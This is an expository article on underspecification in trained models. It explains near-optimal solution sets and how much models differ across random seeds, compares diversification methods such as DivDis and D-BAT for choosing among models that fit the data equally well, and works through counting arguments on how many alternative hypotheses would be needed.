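# Whether listing or constraining alternative solutions can settle what training leaves open in large models

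## What training data leave undecided

A model is underspecified when several versions of it satisfy the training data and objective equally well but behave differently on other inputs. A common example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. In the version given in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A model that recognises the animal labels every photograph correctly, but so does one that uses only the background, so the photographs give no reason to prefer either. The two models differ when shown a cow in a desert, which the first labels "cow" and the second "camel".

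A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the label, and it is spurious if it stops predicting the label outside the training data. Spurious cues are common. Lee and colleagues note that many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting the drain and then fail on untreated patients.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference for the problem. It distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the most accurate model on the training data has to use a spurious cue. The paper's example of that failure is surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignores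 the ink loses accuracy. Every well-trained model would then rely on the ink. Under underspecification, a sound model fits just as well as a faulty one, and the training procedure may return either.

### The near-optimal set

Training searches a class of functions F for one with a low loss, a number that measures how far a model's predictions fall from the correct labels. The near-optimal set contains every model in the class whose loss lies within a small tolerance of the best. If f̂ is the best model, L(f) is the loss of model f and ε is the tolerance, the set is

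R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with a tolerance that typically corresponds to a 1–3% drop in accuracy. The set's other name, "Rashomon set", comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film about conflicting accounts of one event. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into statistical modelling in 2001.

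Lee and colleagues use a stricter version, L(f) ≤ ε, and conclude from it that two models with almost no loss on a distribution of inputs make almost the same predictions there. A validation set from the same source therefore cannot separate them, however large it is. The animal model and the background model would still score about the same on ten thousand more photographs of cows on grass.

When several solutions fit the data equally well, training still returns only one. Inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture, its pretraining and its optimiser to reach some solutions rather than others, determines which one.

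### A linear model with seven free directions

A simple version of the cow and camel problem can be solved by hand. Each cue has the value +1 when it points to a cow and −1 when it points to a camel. The model computes w₁ × animal + w₂ × background, with a target of +1 for cows and −1 for camels. A cow on grass requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. A camel on sand requires the same equation with the signs reversed, so it adds no constraint. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 therefore fits both cases perfectly. A cow in the desert scores w₁ − w₂, which can take any value along that line.

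Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. The two cues always agree in the training photographs, so each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. If the weights start at (0.3, −0.3), they end at (0.8, 0.2), and the model classifies the desert cow as a cow. If they start at (−0.3, 0.3), they end at (0.2, 0.8), and the model classifies it as a camel. If they start at (0, 0), they end at (0.5, 0.5), and the desert cow scores zero.

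The same reasoning applies with 10 weights and 3 examples. Let X be the 3 × 10 matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let y be the vector of targets, so a perfect fit is a solution of Xw = y. If the examples are independent, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the other two, then the vectors v with Xv = 0 form a space of dimension 10 − 3 = 7. Adding any of these vectors to a perfect fit gives another perfect fit. Each is a free direction, a way of changing a model's parameters that leaves its training loss unchanged. Adding v shifts the prediction on a new input x by v·x. This shift is zero for every free direction only if x is a weighted sum of the three training inputs. For any other x and any number, some perfect fit predicts that number.

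Gradient descent from zero picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, a simple case of inductive bias. This preference is sensible but does not make the result safe on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights are drawn at random and stay fixed, and training sets the rest by the same smallest-weights rule. In the limit of large networks and datasets, two networks with independently drawn first layers have the same error on ordinary test inputs. Yet a small shift of the inputs, chosen to disrupt one network, roughly triples that network's error and hardly affects the other's.

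### Free directions in large networks

The subtraction 10 − 3 = 7 carries over to neural networks. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considered a network with n parameters and d training examples, where n is larger than d. Each example imposes one equation, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, on the parameters. Each equation normally removes one dimension, so the set of perfect fits, if there are any, is generically a smooth manifold of dimension n − d. "Generically" means possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels, which removes coincidences such as two solution surfaces that touch without crossing. If each label has ℓ components, each example supplies ℓ equations and the dimension is n − ℓd.

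Cooper assumes smooth activation functions (the function that each unit applies to its input), a loss that adds up powers of the errors, and an exact fit. Cooper proved that an exact fit exists for certain feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as the training set has examples, which is far wider than most networks in use. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states an expectation, without proof, that perfect fits appear at much smaller widths.

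Many real systems fall outside the theorem. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million parameters and usually trains on about 1.3 million images with 1,000 outputs each. This gives far more equations than unknowns, so the formula yields no free directions. Large language models also fall outside the theorem because they do not fit their pretraining text exactly. But a system can be underspecified without exact ties. When the tolerance ε is above zero, the near-optimal set includes a small neighbourhood around any model whose loss is strictly within the tolerance, and directions in which the loss rises slowly matter almost as much as directions in which it stays flat. The theorem proves that exact ties can be plentiful, but the dimension n − d does not measure how underspecified a given system is.

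### Parameters, functions and behaviour that matters

Many free directions in the parameters do not necessarily mean many different models. The number of free directions is easy to confuse with the number of distinct functions, or with the number of differences in behaviour that anyone cares about.

Some changes to the parameters leave a network's output the same on every input. For example, two hidden units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, about 10¹⁵⁸, and all of them give the same function. Reordering moves the parameters between separate points, but other symmetries are continuous and so add free directions. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights has no effect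 on the output. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have continuous symmetries in their attention layers, where an invertible change to one weight matrix can cancel a matching change to another. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) attributes much of the high dimension of the minima to such symmetries.

How much these symmetries explain depends on the network. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) studied the functional dimension of ReLU networks, the largest number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function. They proved that for every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two, this maximum equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Rescaling removes one dimension per hidden unit, and no other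 dimensions are lost at parameter settings that reach this maximum.

A ReLU network with 10 inputs, one layer of 100 hidden units and 1 output has 1,201 parameters. Rescaling accounts for 100 dimensions, leaving 1,101 that change the function. If 200 training examples each remove one more, about 900 directions remain in which the network fits the data equally well but computes something different elsewhere. This figure is rough because Cooper's theorem requires smoothness and ReLU has a corner at zero. Other parameter settings of the same network can have far more redundancy. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) estimated from experiments on freshly initialised networks that the chance of having no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling falls towards zero as networks get deeper and rises towards one as they get wider.

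Distinct functions can be interchangeable in practice. Two cow classifiers, for example, may differ only on images of static that no camera will ever take. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, reserves the word "multiplicity" for variation in behaviour that "holds contextual value". Under its formal definition, two models exhibit multiplicity if they score within set thresholds of each other on chosen measures of performance but differ by more than another threshold on some further measure, such as fairness or accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Somebody has to choose that further measure on grounds other than training performance.

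Training data can leave many directions in a model's parameter space undetermined without affecting its predictions, but a single undetermined direction can also change them greatly. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a textbook epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of infection D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Many pairs of β and D fit the counts equally well, but their forecasts of the peak differ by orders of magnitude.

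### Models that differ only in their random seed

The same researchers then tested for underspecification in working deep-learning systems. Nobody can list the near-optimal set of a large network, so they sampled it by training the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail between runs. This was usually the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They confirmed that the resulting models scored almost equally on ordinary held-out data. Then they ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs built to probe one particular property. They checked whether the stress-test scores varied between models, whether ordinary accuracy predicted that variation, and whether the differences were systematic or noise.

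Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, trained on a standard collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated ones. The increase in spread varied a good deal between tests. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

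Copies with equal accuracy also disagreed about individual images. On average, two copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. More data did not remove the problem. When the experiment was repeated with 30 copies of a larger model that had first trained on a much bigger image collection, accuracy was higher on every test. The spread in accuracy shrank to 0.8 points on pixelated images, but on low-contrast images it was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

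The language study used BERT, a text model with 340 million parameters. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it 5 times from different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models for scoring how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well, with scores that had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. For the stress test, they measured how similar each model rated "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", then compared that with its score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They repeated this for many professions. A model that makes no use of gender should show no gap between the two scores. They correlated each model's gaps with the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics, and the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. This correlation was only weakly related to performance on the main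 task (a rank correlation of 0.21), so a good score did not require the stereotype. The pretraining seed still affected the results after fine-tuning.

Studies before D'Amour and colleagues' 2020 paper had already found that a fine-tuned language model's stress-test scores can vary with the fine-tuning seed. The 2020 paper extended that finding to the pretraining seed and showed the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging and hospital records. ResNet-50 and BERT are small by current standards, and there is some evidence that the seed matters less as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far language models from different seeds differ in the probabilities they assign to the next word or word fragment. Late in training, the larger models became more similar again, but the smaller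 ones never did. However, this measure is an average over text and is dominated by frequent words, so underspecified models can agree on it and still differ elsewhere.

In a small artificial world, Yang and Park (2026) found that models with similar pretraining losses can generalize differently after fine-tuning (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*). They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers, identical except for the seed, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, and the final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. Median accuracy was 0.89 on new problems of the same kind, but accuracy on problems that mixed the two regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 depending on the seed.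 Choosing models by pretraining loss hardly helped. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, 2 reached 0.30 on mixed problems, about the same rate as in the whole group.

Yang and Park also trained two poor models to imitate a good model's outputs on pretraining text. The poor models came to agree with the good one more often, but their accuracy on mixed problems stayed at 0.07. When they were instead trained to copy the good model's internal representation of the cities, their accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Copying representations also helped in two real language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The sevenfold spread between seeds was measured only in the artificial world, and how large it would be in a frontier model is unknown.

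### Two remedies

When several models fit the training data, choosing among them requires something other than fit. One remedy is diversification, which involves training several models to fit the data while pushing them to differ, then using extra information to pick one. For the cow classifier, the label of a single desert photograph would be enough, provided the candidates include both the animal model and the background model. The other remedy is a secondary objective, a training requirement beyond fitting the data, such as a penalty for relying on the background.

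D'Amour and colleagues expect such requirements to cause little loss of ordinary accuracy when underspecification is the main problem, since an acceptable model is already in the near-optimal set. In a preliminary test on hospital records, they first had to suspect the time stamps, which reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's state. A model that predicts kidney injury did just as well on ordinary data after they removed the time stamps.

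## Training several models that fit the data but disagree

Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm called DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", for problems like the cow and camel photographs. Besides the labelled training data, it uses target data, which are unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the model. For the animal classifier, these might be photographs of both animals against both backgrounds.

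The near-optimal set can contain infinitely many functions, and there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two of them are. DivDis makes the search for alternatives more manageable by comparing functions only by their predictions on the target inputs. It therefore treats two functions that agree on all of those inputs as one hypothesis, even if they differ on others.

### The DivDis objective

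In a DivDis network, a shared body turns an input into a list of numbers, and several heads each turn those numbers into a prediction. Each head is a final layer that represents one hypothesis. Training minimises a sum of three losses.

The fitting loss is the usual classification loss, which penalizes each head for assigning low probability to the correct labels in the training data.

The diversity loss applies to each pair of heads and uses only the target data. It is the mutual information between their predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

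I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of labels a and b. Here p(a, b) is the share of target inputs on which head i predicts a and head j predicts b, p(a) is the share on which head i predicts a, and p(b) is the share on which head j predicts b. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent. The heads output probabilities instead of definite labels, so the program estimates p(a, b) by multiplying head i's probability for a by head j's probability for b and averaging the products over a batch of inputs.

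A head could reach zero mutual information by answering "cow" to every target photograph, because a constant answer reveals nothing about any other head. A third loss discourages this. It charges a head when the overall mix of labels it predicts on the target data departs from an expected mix p(y), which by default is the mix in the training data. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The full objective is

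Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ),

where p(ŷᵢ) is the mix of labels that head i predicts, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third losses. A training step costs about twice as much as usual, since the network has to process one batch of training inputs and one of target inputs. After training, the user picks a head, typically by labelling a few target inputs on which the heads disagree.

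### Independence or opposition

Lee and colleagues reject a simpler way to make heads differ, which is to reward them for giving opposite answers, because opposite answers can come from the same cue. If one head labels target photographs by their background, and another does the same but swaps the two labels, they disagree on every photograph even though neither uses the animal.

If the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, a head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on half of the photographs. Each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs on 1/4 of the photographs, as it would if the answers were independent (1/2 × 1/2), so the mutual information is zero. For the background head and one that always gives the opposite answer, only two pairs occur, each on half of the photographs, so the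 mutual information is log 2, the largest possible value for two yes-or-no predictions. Because DivDis penalises mutual information, it favours the pair that uses different cues.

D-BAT ("diversity by disagreement training"), which appeared in the same month as DivDis, rewards opposition. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, first train one model in the ordinary way. They then train a second, entirely separate network to fit the same training data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first model on unlabelled inputs. For a single input the penalty is

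A = −log [ p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign. The bracket is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The penalty is zero when both models are certain and contradict each other. Each further model pays a penalty for agreeing with any of the earlier ones.

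The worst-case argument for D-BAT assumes that some unknown rule is correct on both the training data and the target data. This rule must belong to the near-optimal set because it is correct on the training data. The first model's error on the target data therefore cannot exceed its disagreement there with the most different member of the set. D-BAT trains its second model to try to find that member.

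Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that the method works in a small case with two equally predictive cues. In the animal example, suppose the first model uses only the background, and the unlabelled photographs show only the combinations missing from training, cows on sand and camels on grass. The first model gets all of them wrong. A second model that contradicts it on every photograph must label them all correctly, so it classifies by the animal.

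They train the models in sequence because training them together was unstable and tended to lose the simplest solution, which may be the right one. A network can also reduce the penalty without learning a new cue. If it can easily tell the unlabelled inputs from the training inputs, it can just change its answers on the unlabelled ones. They found that larger networks did this more readily and needed a smaller weight on the penalty. Across their experiments, the best weight ranged from one millionth to 1.

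Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information the wrong measure of diversity. Their counterexample uses unlabelled data on which the two cues always conflict. The animal model and the background model then make opposite predictions in every case, so by mutual information they are no more diverse than two identical models. But D-BAT has the reverse problem on the evenly mixed photographs, where it penalises the same two models for agreeing on half of the cases.

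Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved that whether D-BAT or DivDis works better depends on the unlabelled data. They analysed a two-dimensional task in which the first model has learned the spurious cue. D-BAT's second model recovers the true rule when the spurious cue is always wrong on the unlabelled data, while a version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses in sequence recovers it when the cue is right half the time. A user who does not know how often the spurious cue is right on the unlabelled data therefore cannot tell which method to use.

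### Models that respond to different changes in the input

DivDis and D-BAT define difference by the models' answers. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define it by the changes in the input to which a model responds. A model's input gradient g lists how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For each pair of models and each training image, their independence loss is

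cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / ( |g₁|² |g₂|² ),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. In that case, for very small random changes to the image, one model's response reveals nothing about the other's.

Requiring input gradients to be at right angles guarantees that two models differ, but not that each one isolates a meaningful cue. In the linear cow classifier, a model's input gradient is its pair of weights. The pure animal model (1, 0) and the pure background model (0, 1) are at right angles, as intended, but so are the models (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3). These two also fit the training photographs perfectly, since each model's weights add up to 1, yet both mix the two cues.

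With real images, the loss on its own can also produce models that differ in no useful way. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, and the low-dimensional surface they occupy is called the data manifold. Two models' gradients can be at right angles merely because they include changes that never occur in photographs, such as flickers in single pixels. The models may then give identical answers on every real image.

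To prevent this, Teney and colleagues add an on-manifold loss. They estimate the manifold from unlabelled images, either with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the data vary, or with a neural network that learns to compress images. The loss is the squared distance between a model's gradient and the closest direction along the manifold. Minimizing this distance makes the models sensitive to the kinds of variation found in natural images.

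They tested both losses on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a car or truck. In training, any one of the pictures was enough to predict the label, but in each of the four tests only one was. An ordinary model learned to rely on the handwritten digit and scored about 50%, or chance, on the other three tests. With the independence loss alone, the best of 1,024 models reached only 58.1% on house numbers. With the on-manifold loss added, the best of 8 models reached 85.1%. Training each model further on the parts of the image it relied on most raised this to 90.9%, close to the 92.4% from training directly on data for that test.

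### Results on small classifiers

The published results for all three methods date from 2022 and 2023 and come from classifiers that are small by current standards.

Lee and colleagues began with points on a plane. The two training classes occupied the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, while the target data covered all four. Any straight line through the centre that passes between the two classes separates them perfectly, so the near-optimal linear classifiers differ only in the line's angle, which can vary over a quarter turn. The researchers trained 20 linear heads, and the resulting lines spread across the whole range, which is good coverage, but of a set that varies in only one dimension.

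A harder test used Waterbirds, a set of photographs made by pasting land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of training photographs. Lee and colleagues removed the 240 mismatched photographs from the 4,795 in the training set, so the background matched the bird in every photograph that remained. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. Without the loss that discourages constant answers, DivDis scored 77.5%.

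DivDis also worked on text. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lee and colleagues altered the training data so that negation words such as "never" were perfectly correlated with the label. Ordinary training then had a worst-group accuracy of 22.8%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, while DivDis reached 71.5%.

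In these experiments, the researchers built the spurious correlation themselves and knew there were two cues to find. The Camelyon17 dataset is closer to real use. It contains microscope images of lymph nodes, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. With about 456,000 labelled and 600,000 unlabelled images, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five earlier methods that also used unlabelled images.

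Other results on Camelyon17 are hard to rank against this. D-BAT scored 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from the benchmark's validation hospital, the kind that DivDis used. Teney and colleagues report 82.5%, but they trained only small classifiers on the fixed outputs of an existing network and used test labels to pick the best ones. The baselines also differed, since ordinary training scored 80.3% in the D-BAT experiments and 68.4% in theirs.

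D-BAT's gains also depended on the dataset. On the standard version of Waterbirds, it raised overall accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7%. On Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in several visual styles, any gain from a single D-BAT model over an ordinary one was within the margin of error.

DivDis did poorly on the standard version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour and the spurious cue is gender. It was compared with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains one model and then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The settings for both methods can be chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires annotations of each image's group, or by average accuracy, which does not. The table gives the worst-group accuracy under each choice.

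| Dataset and criterion for choosing settings | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 40.6% | 55.0% |

DivDis depends much less on group annotations than JTT, but when annotations are available, JTT does far better on CelebA. This may be because the standard training sets contain some counterexamples to the spurious cue, which JTT can use directly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Waterbirds also contains such counterexamples and the two methods are nearly equal there.

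Lee and colleagues also made four versions of CelebA with other pairs of attributes and no counterexamples. DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy on three of them. On the fourth, where the label was wavy hair and the spurious cue was high cheekbones, it reached 67.1%, while ordinary training reached 71.9%.

The collages test more than two cues. With four heads, one per cue, the best DivDis scores were 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on cars and trucks. Training directly on cars and trucks gives about 69%, so DivDis had barely learned that cue.

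### Why different random seeds are not enough

An ordinary ensemble combines the predictions of several models trained from different random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models can behave quite differently on stress tests, so an ensemble may provide some of the alternatives without any special loss. It may miss others because all its members share the same inductive bias.

In the linear cow classifier, models that start with small random weights all end close to (0.5, 0.5), so changing the seed almost never produces the pure animal model at (1, 0). Lee and colleagues saw this pattern in a task with three equally useful cues. Independently trained models all used the three cues about equally, while DivDis heads relied much more on single cues.

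In deep networks, the shared bias is often towards the easiest cue. Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits in which every digit had its own colour, then tested them with random colours. Ordinary models had learned the colour and scored 12.3%, where guessing gives 10%. The better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. Training more ordinary models from different seeds would not help much, because each would learn the colour again. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows theoretically that the standard training method favours the spurious cue in one stylised problem.

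On Camelyon17, accuracy on new hospitals varies widely between complete networks trained from different seeds. But when Teney and colleagues kept one network fixed and retrained only its final classifier, the seed made almost no difference. With the independence loss added, the same fixed network gave some classifiers with accuracy well above the usual level and others well below it. The network had already extracted useful cues that ordinary classifier training never used.

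Selection also helps little if no model in the ensemble is good. When Lee and colleagues applied the selection step of DivDis to the ordinary ensemble on Waterbirds with the complete correlation, worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 36.0%.

The comparison favours DivDis in one respect, because DivDis trained on unlabelled photographs in which birds and backgrounds appeared in new combinations and the ordinary ensemble did not. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra data instead of the disagreement. An experiment on the chest X-rays, where the drain is the spurious cue, partly separates these two effects. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with pseudo-labelling, in which a model also learns from its own guesses on the unlabelled images. On patients without a drain, they measured how reliably each model ranked a sick patient above a healthy one, on a scale where 0.5 is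 chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary training scored 0.717, pseudo-labelling 0.721 and DivDis 0.737. Disagreement accounted for most of this small improvement.

### Disagreement as a warning

Diverse models can also be useful when nobody selects one, because their disagreement about a new input suggests that the training data do not determine the answer. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with ensembles of four models trained on five kinds of image and then given images from another collection. The ordinary ensemble often assigned a probability above 0.9 to its answer, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7. On familiar images, the D-BAT ensemble's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

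*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses several heads to recognise unfamiliar inputs in satellite and aerial imaging. Its network is a spiking one, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Each training image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the correct labels for the clean images, while a further loss pushes their predictions apart on the blurred ones. This removes the need to collect separate unlabelled data, but it assumes that blurred images are a good stand-in for the unfamiliar ones the system will receive.

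*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses multiple hypotheses in test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps adjusting to the inputs it receives in use.

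## How many alternatives would have to be generated

The experiments on real images and text usually trained two to four hypotheses. Choosing among them helps only if one is right or nearly right. Whether that few is enough depends on how many different ways there are to fit the training data.

Benoit and colleagues start from the fact that n new inputs with q possible labels can be labelled in qⁿ ways. The training data fix the answers only on the training inputs. If the model class can represent every labelling, as large neural networks roughly can, a model can fit the training data perfectly and still label the new inputs in any of these qⁿ ways. Ten new photographs of cows and camels have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings. The Camelyon17 experiment with DivDis used about 600,000 unlabelled images and two classes, so the number of labellings has more than 180,000 digits.

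### Diverse hypotheses that are all wrong

Diversification is supposed to avoid a search through all these labellings. If a few hypotheses lie far apart, one may land near the truth. Benoit and colleagues prove that distance alone does not guarantee this. They show in Proposition 2 that, for two classes and n new inputs, 2n − 1 hypotheses can agree with one another on at most half of the inputs, as diversification requires, while none gets more than half right.

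The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. The 4 × 4 version has the rows (+ + + +), (+ − + −), (+ + − −) and (+ − − +). Reversing every sign in each row gives four more. If + stands for "cow" and − for "camel", each of the eight rows is a way to label four new photographs. Any two of these labellings agree on two photographs or on none. The table shows how many photographs each of the other seven labellings gets right if (+ + − −) is correct.

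| Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | cow | camel | camel | the truth |
| cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |
| camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |

Four photographs have 16 possible labellings, so the true one may not be among these eight. If it isn't, we can pick any one of the eight, find the photographs where it differs from the true labelling, and reverse the answers on those photographs in all eight. The labelling we picked then matches the true one, and every pair of labellings still agrees on as many photographs as before.

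Benoit and colleagues state the result for every n, but the proof works only where a Hadamard matrix of size n exists, which requires n to be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The claim is false for n = 3, because it would need five labellings of three inputs that all differ from one another in at least two places, and there are at most four. This gap hardly affects the argument, since the construction works for every power of two. A second version covers some problems with more classes. For example, with three classes and nine inputs, there can be 26 mutually diverse hypotheses that each get at most three inputs right.

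Proposition 2 shows that a bad set of diverse hypotheses exists, not that training would produce one. But sets chosen without any knowledge of the problem would not do well either. For 100 inputs, the proposition's formula gives 199 hypotheses. The best of 199 random labellings would get about 64 inputs right on average. Yet Lee and colleagues and Pagliardini and colleagues mostly needed only two hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the network's inductive bias, and not diversity alone, must have steered those hypotheses towards good solutions.

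### The cost of covering every labelling

A user might settle for a hypothesis that is nearly right. Suppose there are 100 new inputs with two possible labels each, and the user wants a collection of hypotheses that is certain to include one with at most 10 errors, whatever the true labelling is. A single hypothesis is within 10 errors of

C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 10) ≈ 1.94 × 10¹³

labellings, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰ labellings in total. Even if no two hypotheses covered the same labelling, the collection would need at least

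1.27 × 10³⁰ / 1.94 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁶

hypotheses. At a million hypotheses per second, generating them would take about 2,000 years. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 200 inputs and 20 errors, the same error rate, it is about 9 × 10³².

Guaranteeing 50% accuracy, by contrast, takes only two hypotheses, one that always answers "cow" and one that always answers "camel". One of them must be right at least half of the time. The need for many more hypotheses comes almost entirely from requiring accuracy well above chance without assuming anything about the true labelling.

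### Counting cues instead of labellings

The main objection to these counts is that most labellings are not realistic alternatives. Almost all of them assign "cow" and "camel" with no discernible pattern, and no one expects a trained model to do that.

Suppose that animal photographs have five cues, such as the animal, the background and the lighting. Each cue has two values, one pointing to "cow" and the other to "camel", and all five cues agree in every training photograph. The training data then contain only two of the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A function can give either label to each of the other 30, so 2³⁰ functions, about a billion, fit the training data. Only five of these functions use a single cue.

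The number of alternatives ranges from five to a billion, depending on how complicated the functions are allowed to be. Five functions use a single cue. Two cues can be combined in two ways that fit the training data, because the model can answer "cow" either when both cues point to a cow or when at least one does. There are 10 pairs of cues, so combining two cues adds 20 functions. The rest of the count is in the table.

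| Most cues a function may use | Functions that fit the training data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 575 |
| 4 | 81,315 |
| 5 | 1,073,741,824 |

Five well-separated heads could cover every possibility if the right function uses one cue, but 575 would be needed if it may combine three. That is far more heads than any of the diversification experiments trained on photographs. The reply therefore works only with assumptions about how simple the right function is and which features count as cues.

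### The dimension of the data

The dimension of the data manifold, the surface that natural images occupy, gives a rough limit on how many independent cues a photograph contains. Teney and colleagues call two models independent when their input gradients are at right angles, and they require each gradient to lie along the manifold. A d-dimensional space has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so the number of mutually independent models cannot exceed the dimension of the manifold.

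They estimated this dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points. For the collages of four small pictures, the estimate was about 24. Using 4 to 24 models gave excellent results, but the method failed with more than 24. For the Camelyon17 tumour images, the estimate was 12, and the gains levelled off at about 10 to 14 models. These numbers are small enough to be practical and far smaller than the number of labellings.

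However, the dimension limits only the size of each set of independent models, not how many such sets exist. In the linear cow classifier, which has two dimensions, at most two models can be at right angles to each other. But every model that fits the data, except (0.5, 0.5), has a partner at right angles to it. The model with weights (a, 1 − a) is paired with the model (b, 1 − b), where b = (a − 1)/(2a − 1). There are infinitely many such pairs, and only one consists of the pure animal model and the pure background model.

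A complete set may also contain no model close to the right one. The cosine between two directions measures how well they line up, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they are the same. If 24 directions in a 24-dimensional space are all at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with any other direction add up to 1. At least one cosine must then have an absolute value of 1/√24 ≈ 0.2 or more, but that can still mean an angle of 78 degrees. Twenty-four independent models could therefore all be poor matches for the desired one.

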